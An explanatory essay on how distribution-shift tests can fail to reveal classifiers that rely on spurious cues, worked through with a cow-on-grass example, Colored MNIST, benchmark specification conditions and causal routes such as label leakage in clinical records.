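# Why distribution-shift tests can miss models that reason from the wrong evidence

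## What a distribution-shift test measures and what it is taken to prove

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and developers then test them on new examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later tested or used on, such as scans from a new hospital, pictures from a new camera, or photographs from a new country. Developers run distribution-shift tests to see whether a model stays accurate on such data. Many also take a good result as a sign that the model bases its answers on the right evidence, which is much harder to establish.

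Suppose developers train a classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs from one country, where most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The classifier learns to go by the ground and ignore the animal, but the developers don't know this. When they test it on photographs from a second country, its accuracy holds up because the cows there also stand on grass. The developers mistakenly conclude that the classifier can recognise a cow anywhere.

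The cow example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who ran photographs through a commercial image tagger in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The tagger labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea in a thought experiment about a network that labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The network's mistakes on cows at the beach reveal that it relies on the landscape. The second country has no comparable case to expose that reliance.

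### The terms, applied to the cows

The developers trained the classifier on most of the photographs from the first country and held back others for testing. Researchers call the held-out photographs in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same source as the training data. The photographs from the second country are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Each country is a domain, meaning one source or condition of data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, the paper that introduced a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, give the idea a formal shape. Every domain *d* has its own distribution *P*<sub>d</sub> over inputs and labels, and the training data come from a mixture of domains:

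*P*<sub>train</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> *q*<sub>d</sub> *P*<sub>d</sub>

The weight *q*<sub>d</sub> is the share of the data that domain *d* supplies. The test distribution has the same form but different weights. It may include domains that had no weight in training, like the second country, or change the proportions of domains the model has already seen. This definition doesn't mention grass, so two countries can count as different domains because of their light, cattle breeds or cameras, even if the correlation between cows and grass is the same in both.

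Standard training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training data. The model can use any feature that lowers that error, and using grass lowers it a great deal.

The designers wanted the classifier to go by the shape of the animal. The features that designers want a model to use are the intended evidence. Grass is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not intended evidence. Reliance on a cue is the degree to which the model's output would change if someone changed the cue and kept all else the same, for instance by swapping the grass under a cow for sand. A model with no reliance on the ground would give the same answer for both pictures. This property is called *counterfactual invariance*, as *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) explains. Reliance can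 also be partial, since a classifier can weigh the hump and the sand together.

Accuracy on a test set depends both on how well grass predicts cows in the photographs and on how much the classifier's answer depends on grass. The word "correlation" often obscures the difference between these two facts, only the second of which is about the classifier.

### Three questions and one score

People use a single OOD score to answer three different questions:

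1. Does the model's accuracy hold on these new data?
2. Does the model rely on the spurious cue?
3. Would the model fail in some other setting?

The score answers only the question about accuracy on these data. Suppose that grass lies behind 80% of the cows in the first country and 90% of the cows in the second, the figures Arjovsky and colleagues use for their two sets of photographs. A classifier that looks at nothing but the ground gets 80% of the cows right at home and 90% abroad. Its accuracy on cows has gone up by ten points, and its reliance on grass is total in both places. (Arjovsky and colleagues had another use for the figures. They wanted to train on both sets and let the difference between them mark the background as an unstable cue, and they warned that a model trained on the pooled photographs may still use the background.)

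A fall in accuracy is no better a guide to which evidence a model relies on. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, and tested it at nine new locations in the same region of the American Southwest. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The background was a likely cause, because each camera photographs the same patch of ground for months, so they trained another classifier on pictures cropped to the animal. This removed most of the background, but the error still more than doubled, from 8.1% to 19.6%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, so the background may well account for part of it, but something else contributed too. Some of the cameras use infrared and others a white flash, and animals can appear blurred, half hidden by bushes,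 or too close to the lens. A classifier that never used the background could misclassify pictures like these simply because they differ from the ones it was trained on.

A low score does not always reflect the shift. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) notes that when a weak model sorts dogs by breed, its mistakes often come from having learned too little or from mixing up similar breeds, so looking for a spurious cue behind them makes less sense. Among strong models, high accuracy does not show which features each model uses. In the same paper, two image classifiers both scored well on a task involving glasses but relied on different features, including quite different spurious ones.

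To test whether a model relies on a cue, a tester needs cases in which the cue suggests the wrong label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with examples that contain a suspect feature but not the label that usually goes with it, and measures how often the model gives the usual label anyway. It then compares that rate with the rate when the feature is absent, and only features that pass this screen go on to a further check with edited inputs. For the cow classifier, the cases needed would be photographs of camels on grass and cows on sand. If the second country supplies none, a classifier that uses the ground and one that uses the animal will give the same answers, provided neither makes mistakes in recognizing what it uses, and no score can separate them. If it supplies a few, the classifier that uses the ground will lose a few points, which a tester could easily attribute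 to bad light.

Whether a model fails in a new setting depends on both the model and the setting. A classifier that relies on the ground in an image will do badly at the seaside, but one that doesn't might still fail in fog. Users who know what a model relies on can tell which settings to worry about, and they learn very little about this from its score in another grassy country.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

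Researchers disagree on what makes a cue spurious. Some call a cue spurious if it is not the evidence the task calls for. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, describe heuristics that work for most training examples but "are not inherent to the task of interest", such as associating green pasture with the label "cow". Others call a cue spurious if its link with the label is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, and Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, define spurious correlations as ones that fail under natural distribution shifts.

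Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that 36% treated a cue as spurious because it was irrelevant to the task and 44% because it did not generalise; some papers did both. Only 4% used a causal definition, the usual one in statistics. They also found that papers which appeal to generalisation rarely specify which data a cue has to generalise to. This matters because no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so every cue would be spurious if it had to generalise to all of them. If researchers instead consider only "natural" shifts, whether a cue counts as spurious can depend on whether the new photographs come from another city or another continent.

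The two definitions often pick out the same cues, but not always. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but someone could predict the tide from the moonlight fairly well, year after year.

Here, a cue is "spurious" if the designers did not want the classifier to rely on it. Grass is a spurious cue for cows because the designers wanted the classifier to look at the animal, whether or not cows ever leave the grass. If "spurious" instead meant unstable, and the test's domains were the only check on stability, then no cue that survived every tested shift could be spurious, and we could not ask whether shift tests overlook such cues. Grass predicted cows in both countries, so the classifier would have no fault for the test to miss. The definition used here depends on what the designers intended,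 which they may never have spelled out. It also leaves open whether relying on a cue that always works is really a fault.

### The inference

Set out in steps, the reasoning from a passed test to a sound model goes like this:

1. A model that uses the wrong evidence would lose accuracy under distribution shift.
2. This model did not lose accuracy under distribution shift.
3. Therefore this model uses the right evidence.

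Something close to the first premise is widely accepted. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. A shortcut, meaning a rule built on unintended features, does well on held-out data but fails on OOD data, while the intended solution does well on both. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) calls it "conventional wisdom" that models relying on spurious correlations will fail out of distribution, and argues that many popular benchmarks never test for such reliance. People also apply this reasoning to trends across many models. Models with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*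 (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people commonly take this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

The argument is nearly valid. A model may use both right and wrong evidence, so the conclusion should be that it does not use the wrong kind. The second premise reports a measurement and is hard to dispute given enough test data. The first premise is weak because of the words "under distribution shift". If they mean "under some shift or other", the premise is plausible, since some shift, such as to photos of cows on beaches, would usually expose a model's reliance on the wrong evidence. But the argument needs such a model to lose accuracy under the shift that the developers actually tried, and the cow classifier does not.

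*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) offers perhaps the best reason to think the premise that misleading correlations break under distribution shift is nearly true. In a set of restaurant reviews, pizza might appear mostly with praise and sushi with complaints. Swapping the dish would not turn praise into complaint, so the dish has no causal effect on the label. Eisenstein argues that such correlations are unlikely to last, because it is easy to imagine reviews in which they reverse. The argument rests on the principle that a change of domain usually alters only a few parts of a causal system, and that how often things occur together is more likely to change than what words mean. This is a fair reason to expect the link between pizza and praise to break somewhere, but not necessarily in the next dataset a tester picks. If anything, the principle gives reason to expect the opposite,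 because if each shift alters only a few things, any given shift will leave many misleading cues in place.

In a small experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures, but when the positions changed its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing about what they looked like. At least two other rules would have fitted the training pictures, one based on shape and one based on counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a test set with shapes of random size would defeat the pixel-counting rule. But a network that goes by position could well pass that test, even though it is clearly out-of-distribution.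 They also note that a model generalises to new data only if the features it selected are still present after the shift. Yet their criteria for a good out-of-distribution test (a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for most current models) do not include a requirement that the shift remove the correlation between cue and label.

One can repair the premise by limiting it to data where the correlation does not hold. Zhou and colleagues write that models using spurious features will fail on such data, and this is hard to dispute for a model that relies heavily on such a feature. But the other premise then becomes harder to establish, because the tester must show that the correlation was broken in the new data as well as that the model kept its accuracy. Sreekumar and Boddeti can treat a drop in accuracy as the standard sign of spurious correlations partly because they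 generate their own data and deliberately break the correlation. Someone who collects photographs in a second country has not deliberately broken it, and may not have checked how many of the cows in them are on sand.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often distribution-shift tests miss models that reason from the wrong evidence. Theorists have worked out what a shift must change for accuracy to expose such a model, and other researchers have audited benchmarks such as WILDS. Medical researchers have long used external validation, which tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Some testers score each combination of label and cue separately, and others edit a single feature of an input and check whether the answer changes. Researchers have also run experiments on agents that learned the wrong goal and on language models that reach correct answers from the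 wrong evidence.

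## When a shift reveals reliance on a cue: conditions and a worked example

A short calculation shows how far the link between grass and cows has to weaken before a test score exposes a classifier that goes by the grass. Suppose that half the photographs show cows and half show camels. The shape of the animal is the intended evidence, but some animals stand far off or behind bushes, so a classifier that goes by shape gets only 80% of the photographs right. The ground is the cue. In the training country it matches the label 90% of the time, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Suppose too that a cow is as easy to make out on sand as on grass, and likewise a camel. (In statistical terms, shape and ground are independent given the label.)

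Standard training favors the cue that is right more often when shape and ground disagree. In every 100 training photographs, the ground is right and the shape wrong in 18 (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), while the shape is right and the ground wrong in only 8 (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The best predictor on the training data therefore always gives the answer that the ground suggests, whether or not the shape agrees, and it scores 90%, ten points more than the shape classifier. The shape still affects the predictor's confidence, which is about 97% when shape and ground agree and 69% when they don't, but this doesn't change its answers or its accuracy.

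Developers then test both classifiers in other countries, where the animals are just as easy to see but the ground may match the label less often.

| Ground matches the label in | Ground classifier scores | Shape classifier scores | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of test photographs | 90% | 80% | Ground |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | Ground |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Tie |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | Shape |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | Shape |

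The scores rank the classifiers correctly only when the ground matches the label less than 80% of the time, because the shape classifier is right 80% of the time. In the country where the ground matches 85% of the time, the correlation between cows and grass has measurably weakened. The ground classifier still scores five points higher there, so anyone choosing between the two on this evidence would choose the wrong one.

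A tester could look at each classifier's drop in accuracy instead of comparing their scores. The ground classifier loses five points on the way to the 85% country and the shape classifier loses none, so in this example any drop would reveal reliance on the cue. Real drops are harder to interpret, as with the camera traps, and the model that relies on the wrong evidence may not even have the larger drop. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors restricted to features that causally influence the outcome with predictors that used every available feature. Without exception, the predictors with every feature were more accurate in both the original and new domains, and the causal predictors' accuracy fell by at least as much. Designers wouldn't object to every non-causal feature, so these results aren't direct evidence about spurious cues, but they show the same pattern in real data as the top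 rows of the table.

### A second cue

Now suppose that a fence is also visible behind 90% of the cows and only 10% of the camels, independently of the shape and the ground given the label. The best predictor on the training data now takes a majority vote of the three cues. If the ground and the fence agree, they outweigh the shape, and if they disagree, they cancel out and the shape decides. The ground and the fence are both right in 81% of the training photographs. Exactly one of them is right in another 18%, where the shape gives the right answer four times out of five. The predictor's accuracy on the training data is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.954, or 95.4%.

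Suppose a tester suspects that the voting classifier relies on grass, and tests it in a country where cows and camels stand on grass and sand equally often. Its accuracy drops by about ten points, to 85%, but it still beats the shape classifier because the fences are still informative. If the fences become uninformative as well, its accuracy falls to 65%.

While the fences stay reliable, the classifier's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26*q*, where *q* is the share of photographs in which the ground matches the label. Accuracy falls below 80% only when *q* is under about 31%, whereas with a single cue it did so once *q* was just under 80%. With the second cue, the link between ground and label has to reverse, so that most cows stand on sand. Even a complete swap, with *q* at 10%, lowers accuracy only to 74.6%.

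The numbers depend on the two cues being independent given the label. In real pastures, grass and fences probably occur together, so a country that lacks one may well lack the other, which makes the tester's job easier. But real photographs may contain many more than two cues, and nobody has a list of them.

### Why a model uses a cue it does not need

In these calculations it made sense for the model to use the ground, since the ground was better evidence than the shape. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that reliance on such a cue can persist even when the shape is always legible, and they worked out why for a simple class of models.

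They studied only tasks that should be easy. The intended features predict the label perfectly in every domain, and their distribution never changes. The cue is independent of these features given the label, takes only two values in training, and is a separate input, so the model can easily distinguish it from the intended features. Each of these constraints rules out a less basic explanation for failure. If the intended features were noisy, for example, a model would use the cue because it adds information about the label, as the cow classifier does.

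One of their tasks used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and each image came with an extra positive or negative number that stood in for the background colour. The number's sign usually matched the class in training but always matched the wrong class in the test. The stronger the training correlation, the worse the classifier did on the test, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the classes perfectly.

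The classifier was a max-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted such classifiers to the digits without the extra number, larger training sets required larger weights. They don't explain why, though they suspect that larger datasets contain more rare and difficult examples. Whatever the reason, this growth leads the classifier to use the cue. The cue matches the label in a majority of examples but not in the remaining minority. A classifier that ignores the cue needs weights large enough to handle every example. A classifier that uses the cue for the majority only has to add small weights on the digits for the minority, which has far fewer examples. The total weights are then smaller, so the max-margin classifier uses the cue.

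Their theorem puts bounds on the weight the cue receives. Let ‖*w*<sub>all</sub>‖ be the size of the weights needed to classify everything from the intended features, and ‖*w*<sub>min</sub>‖ the size needed for the minority alone. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, then, stated informally:

1 − 2√(‖*w*<sub>min</sub>‖ / ‖*w*<sub>all</sub>‖) ≤ *w*<sub>cue</sub> ≤ ‖*w*<sub>all</sub>‖ / ‖*w*<sub>min</sub>‖ − 1

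If the minority needs only a hundredth of the weight that the whole set needs, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then shifts the classifier's output by at least 1.6 in the wrong direction, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If the cue is uncorrelated with the label, the two required weights are about equal, and the upper bound pushes the cue's weight towards zero. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in required weights a geometric skew.

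They found another mechanism, the statistical skew, in the training procedure itself. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, and at the start every example has about the same influence on each step. If the cue matches the label in 90% of examples, nine examples push the cue's weight up for every one that pushes it down. Later steps could undo this, but by then the errors are small and so are the steps. The cue's contribution relative to that of the intended features shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The decline is slower when the cue and label are more strongly correlated. The skew occurs even in a toy dataset of four points where the max-margin classifier would ignore the cue.

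One experiment isolated the effect of statistical skew in neural networks by using two versions of each image, one with the cue matching the label and one with the cue opposing it. The matching versions were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change what a max-margin classifier has to do, so any extra reliance on the cue must come from the training dynamics. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable when the cue changed.

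The theorems cover linear models on easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that these models don't rely on the cue when neither skew is present. For deep networks, they have experiments and an intuitive argument, and they expect other mechanisms as well. Still, the result shows that a model can rely on the grass even when the cow is enough to classify the image.

It also changes the threshold in the table. When the intended evidence is perfect, the ideal shape classifier scores 100%, so testing in a country where the ground matches the label 85% of the time could be enough to rank the two classifiers correctly. But the difference may be small, because a model that weighs both kinds of evidence will misclassify only some of the photographs where the ground doesn't match the label.

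Sometimes the training data contain no minority of examples in which the cue and the label disagree. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model trained to tell code from prose, on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language. The training data gave the model no way to determine which distinction its trainers intended. Testing it on new Spanish code and English prose, from any source, could not have revealed the mistake.

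### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Two datasets can differ greatly without differing in how a cue relates to the label, which is what matters here. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. A correlation shift changes the strength or direction of a cue's association with the label. A diversity shift introduces kinds of input that the training data lacked, such as cows in snow.

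Their definitions concern the features that don't determine the label, written *z*. Let *p* describe the training data and *q* the test data, let *S* be the values of *z* that occur in only one of the two, and let *T* be the values that occur in both. Then:

*D*<sub>div</sub> = ½ ∫<sub>*S*</sub> |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*

*D*<sub>cor</sub> = ½ ∫<sub>*T*</sub> √(*p*(*z*) *q*(*z*)) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> |*p*(*y*|*z*) − *q*(*y*|*z*)| d*z*

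Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift measures how much of the data is new or has disappeared. Correlation shift measures how much the probability of each label has changed for each value found in both datasets. The square root in its formula gives less weight to values that are rare in either dataset.

In the single-cue cow example, the diversity shift is zero because both countries have grass and sand. The correlation shift is the difference between the two match rates, which is 0.05 for the 85% country, 0.4 for the 50% country and 0.8 for the 10% country. The ground classifier loses its lead at a correlation shift of 0.1, so a shift above zero isn't enough to reveal its reliance on the ground. How large the shift must be depends on how good the intended evidence is, which the correlation shift doesn't measure.

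In practice nobody can compute these integrals directly for photographs, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which dataset an example came from, given the input and its label. They then estimate both quantities from the features the network extracts. They checked the method on Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which most digits of one class are red and most of the other are green. Colour matched the label in 90% of the training examples. When it matched in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the test examples, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0, respectively. The formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the first four estimates are somewhat low, but they follow the right trend.

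Two general-purpose measures of the distance between datasets, the earth mover's distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, hardly changed as the colour cue went from fully reversed to unchanged. The earth mover's distance, for example, went from 0.08 to 0.06. Ye and colleagues then left the red-green cue alone and made the test digits blue. The diversity shift jumped to 0.93 and the maximum mean discrepancy reached its highest value in the comparison, while the correlation shift stayed at zero. A tester who picks the most different data available may therefore get data in which the cue's link to the label is unchanged.

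Diversity shift can lower accuracy, but the drop is hard to interpret. Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line on one colour channel of every small photograph in a dataset, regardless of class. When they made the line brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might, a network's accuracy fell by at least 27 points. In another experiment, most of their training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When all the test pictures were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced this drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. A tester with only the scores could not have found that correlation and might have blamed the tint itself.

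### Passing and failing on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to make standard training fail. The label depends on whether the digit is below five, but they switched a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that reads every digit correctly scores only 75%. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in a third. Researchers often call these domains +90%, +80% and −90%.

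A network that classifies by colour alone would score 90%, 80% and 10% in the three domains, while one that recognises the digits perfectly would score 75% in each. The same colour network would therefore pass a test on the +80% domain, beating the digit network by five points, but do far worse than chance on the −90% domain.

Real networks show the same pattern, though they don't use colour quite so exclusively. Ye and colleagues report 29.9% accuracy for standard training when the test reverses the colours. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because they chose each algorithm's settings by its accuracy on the test domain, which a developer ordinarily can't do. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) likewise found that baseline methods kept high accuracy in the +90% and +80% domains but did poorly in the −90% domain.

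The same paper tried adding a fourth domain. With a +70% domain, the worst score was still very different from the median. With a −80% domain, the two were much closer, and scores varied across domains by only single digits. The +70% domain only added more data in which colour pointed the right way, whereas the −80% domain let the methods train on some data with reversed colours even when the −90% domain was the test. For testers, the number of domains therefore matters less than whether the cue fails in any of them. A colour network with scores of 90%, 80%, 70% and 10% has a median of 75%, which looks respectable despite the 10% score.

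*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) repeated the exercise on medical data, adding an artificial cue to clinical records and then flipping it in the test environment. When the cue was extremely strong, models with standard training relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the flip. The model with the best test score, which was exceptionally high, had learned to rely completely on the reversed cue, and the paper warns that it would transfer very poorly.

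### Well-specified tests and accuracy on the line

The threshold in the cow example is a special case of a general result. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that they call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well to its out-of-distribution data. In a well-specified benchmark, using all the correlations makes models generalise worse. By this standard, the 90% and 85% countries are misspecified tests for the cow classifier, and so is the country that breaks the link with grass but leaves the fences.

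A test is well specified if the cue changes enough. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, requires the non-causal correlations to reverse in the new data or their signal to become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The 10% country meets this condition by reversal and the 50% country by weakening.

Salaudeen and colleagues also prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. This matters because accuracy on the line is easy to observe, while the correlations between cues and labels in a photograph collection are not. The usual definition, which Salaudeen and colleagues repeat in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, requires that for every model *f* under comparison

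|Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>ID</sub>(*f*)) − *a* · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>OOD</sub>(*f*))| ≤ ε

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is a standard rescaling that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%, *a* sets the slope, and ε is how far a model may be from the line. If ε is zero and the slope is positive, the models must rank in the same order on the original and shifted data. But a test that exposes the ground classifier must reverse its ranking relative to the shape classifier. So if the comparison includes both classifiers, no test can expose the ground classifier while keeping every model exactly on a line with positive slope.

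There are several reasons not to discard a test just because accuracies line up on it. Olawale Salaudeen comes close to recommending this in the Stanford article, where he says that such benchmarks "cannot be reliable indicators" of how models will generalise where spurious correlations exist. His warning seems right about the overall score, but it doesn't prove that the data are useless.

The line depends on which models people compare. If a set of classifiers all go by shape, with some more accurate than others, their scores at home and in the 10% country will agree perfectly, even though the same test would expose a ground classifier. Including many half-trained models can have a similar effect, since the gap between bad and good models may keep the correlation high even if the best few rank differently after the shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world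 Datasets* (2022) argues that inverse correlations do occur and that researchers can overlook them. If there is a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, the common practice of choosing models by the former is risky.

Noise in the training labels also affects whether accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained models on Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise and tested them on clean data with a weaker colour cue. With little noise, the models that were more accurate on data like their training data were also more accurate on the new data, but with a lot of noise they were less accurate on it. Noisy labels produced the same inverse pattern on satellite images, but it went away when the researchers stopped training before the model had fitted every noisy label. The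 direction of the relationship therefore depends partly on how the models are trained, not only on the shift.

Perhaps the strongest reason is that a high correlation over a whole dataset can hide a negative one in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides*, Salaudeen and colleagues trained thousands of models and searched the out-of-distribution data for subsets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. On camera-trap photographs from one new location, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 in a subset of up to 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 in a subset of about three quarters of the images.

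They chose these subsets for having negative correlations, so readers should discount the figures somewhat. But they checked the correlations on models they hadn't used to choose the subsets. Random subsets of the same data kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the method isn't simply selecting hard images. The size of the subsets with negative correlations varies a great deal. In PACS, a benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was about 6% of the data. A negative correlation doesn't show which cue is responsible.

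So a strong positive correlation is good evidence that the overall score will not expose reliance on a cue, at least among models like the ones compared. The dataset may still contain photographs that would expose it if scored separately. A departure from the line doesn't guarantee that the test exposes this reliance either. In the 85% country, for example, the ground classifier falls slightly off an exact line but still ranks first.

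### The conditions in plain words

For a model's accuracy on new data to expose its reliance on a cue, all of the following have to be true.

1. **The cue is present in the new data.** If developers crop the photographs so that no ground is visible, the best predictor from the training country has only the shape to go on. It then scores 80%, exactly like the shape classifier, and its preference for the ground goes unnoticed until the ground comes back.

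2. **The cue's link to the label weakens or reverses enough.** It has to become less reliable than the intended evidence if the scores are to put the two classifiers in the right order.

3. **The intended evidence stays usable.** Suppose the new country is foggy, so that shape gives the right answer only 60% of the time, while the ground matches the label 70% of the time. The link with the ground has weakened by 20 points, yet the ground classifier wins by ten. A shift that makes everything harder at once can protect a model that uses the wrong evidence.

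4. **Other cues do not fill in.** Breaking the link with grass achieves little if the fences are still there. The tester has to break the cues together, or reverse one of them far enough to outweigh the rest.

5. **The shift affects enough of the test cases.** If the ground matches the label in 10% of the photographs from one region and 90% of those from everywhere else, that region must supply more than an eighth of the test set before the shape classifier comes out ahead. The test set must also be large enough for the difference to stand out. With 100 photographs, the standard error of a score of 80% is four points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be luck.

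## How a misleading cue survives a change of data

Whether new data will break the link between a cue and a label depends on why the two go together. Grass predicts cows because farmers keep cows where they can graze, and farmers do that nearly everywhere, so photos taken abroad will probably show the same link. If grass predicted cows only because one photographer disliked shooting in barns, the link might not appear in another photographer's pictures. We can draw these causes as arrows, where an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. A cue stays useful as long as the arrows connecting it to the label stay in place.

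### Five causal routes

In medical records, the label often causes the cue. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, leads doctors to order antibiotics, and the order appears in the patient's record. This happens in any hospital where doctors treat sepsis. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* lists treatment among the ways that information about the label can leak into training data. Similarly, a chest drain on an X-ray can reveal a collapsed lung because doctors use drains to treat the condition.

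Fever is also an effect of sepsis, and most designers would want a model to use it, so whether a cue is a cause or an effect of the disease doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. The antibiotics are a problem because doctors order them after they already suspect sepsis. A tester can exclude this cue by counting only predictions made before doctors act. Smith, in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, quotes Donna Tjandra, a co-author of a study of sepsis models, who warns that later data can make a model look strong without helping clinicians.

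Some models pass this check. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The AUC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis, and not at all under two others, when the evaluation counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. But counting only predictions made before the first lactic acid test lowered the AUC to 0.75 under one of the definitions.

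A cue and a label can also share a cause. Age turns hair grey and raises the risk of heart disease, so grey hair predicts heart disease in every country without affecting anyone's heart. Income likewise influences both where people live and how healthy they are. Comparing patients of the same age would remove the correlation between grey hair and heart disease, but testing at another hospital wouldn't.

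In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) distinguish traits that directly cause a disease from traits that only share a cause with it. The first kind includes a high body mass index, which can increase the mass of the heart's left ventricle and also affects the electrocardiogram that a model would read. In one simulation, they made such a trait reverse the meaning of the signal and gave it to 40% of the training patients. When more than 80% of patients in a new population had the trait, a predictor that used only the signal did worse than chance, while one that also used the trait did as well as a predictor fitted to that population. But if the trait and the disease only share a cause, adding the trait can make a predictor less robust. A developer can't tell which situation applies from the correlation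 between trait and disease alone.

Sometimes the shared cause is the way people put the data together, which affects both the cue and the label. Researchers may take mostly sick patients from one source and mostly healthy ones from another, then number the patients source by source. Patient numbers then predict disease, and will do so again in any dataset assembled the same way. Diagnostic codes are a more realistic danger. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) explains that hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so a model that uses them to predict death during the same stay may be relying on a code for brain death. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two collections of hospital records, both carry warnings against this use. A model that used the codes anyway would have the same after-the-fact information in both collections.

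Labelling can completely hide a model's reliance on a misleading cue. If the people who label photographs guess what a distant animal is from the ground it stands on, a classifier that does the same will agree with them even when both are wrong. The same thing happens when graders share a language model's mistake. Another dataset from the same labellers won't reveal the problem, but labels from someone who saw the animals up close would.

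A shift may also leave the cue intact because it changes something else. Suppose a camera-trap classifier tells two species apart by the light, because one is active by day and the other by night. Species affects active hours, which in turn affect lighting. Moving the camera changes the bushes and the angle, but not when the animals are active. A tester would need pictures of each species at an unusual hour to break the link. A new location may supply a few. For example, the photographs that Salaudeen and colleagues picked out, on which the better models did worse, included infrared shots and half-hidden animals.

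A model's predictions can influence decisions that bring about the outcomes later counted in its favour. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because a model predicts default, and the extra cost causes the default. Predictions can also prevent what they predict, as when a high predicted risk of readmission prompts care that keeps the patient out of hospital. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats both as distribution shifts caused by deployment, and uses *D*(θ) for the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. A test on data from before deployment can't include these shifts.

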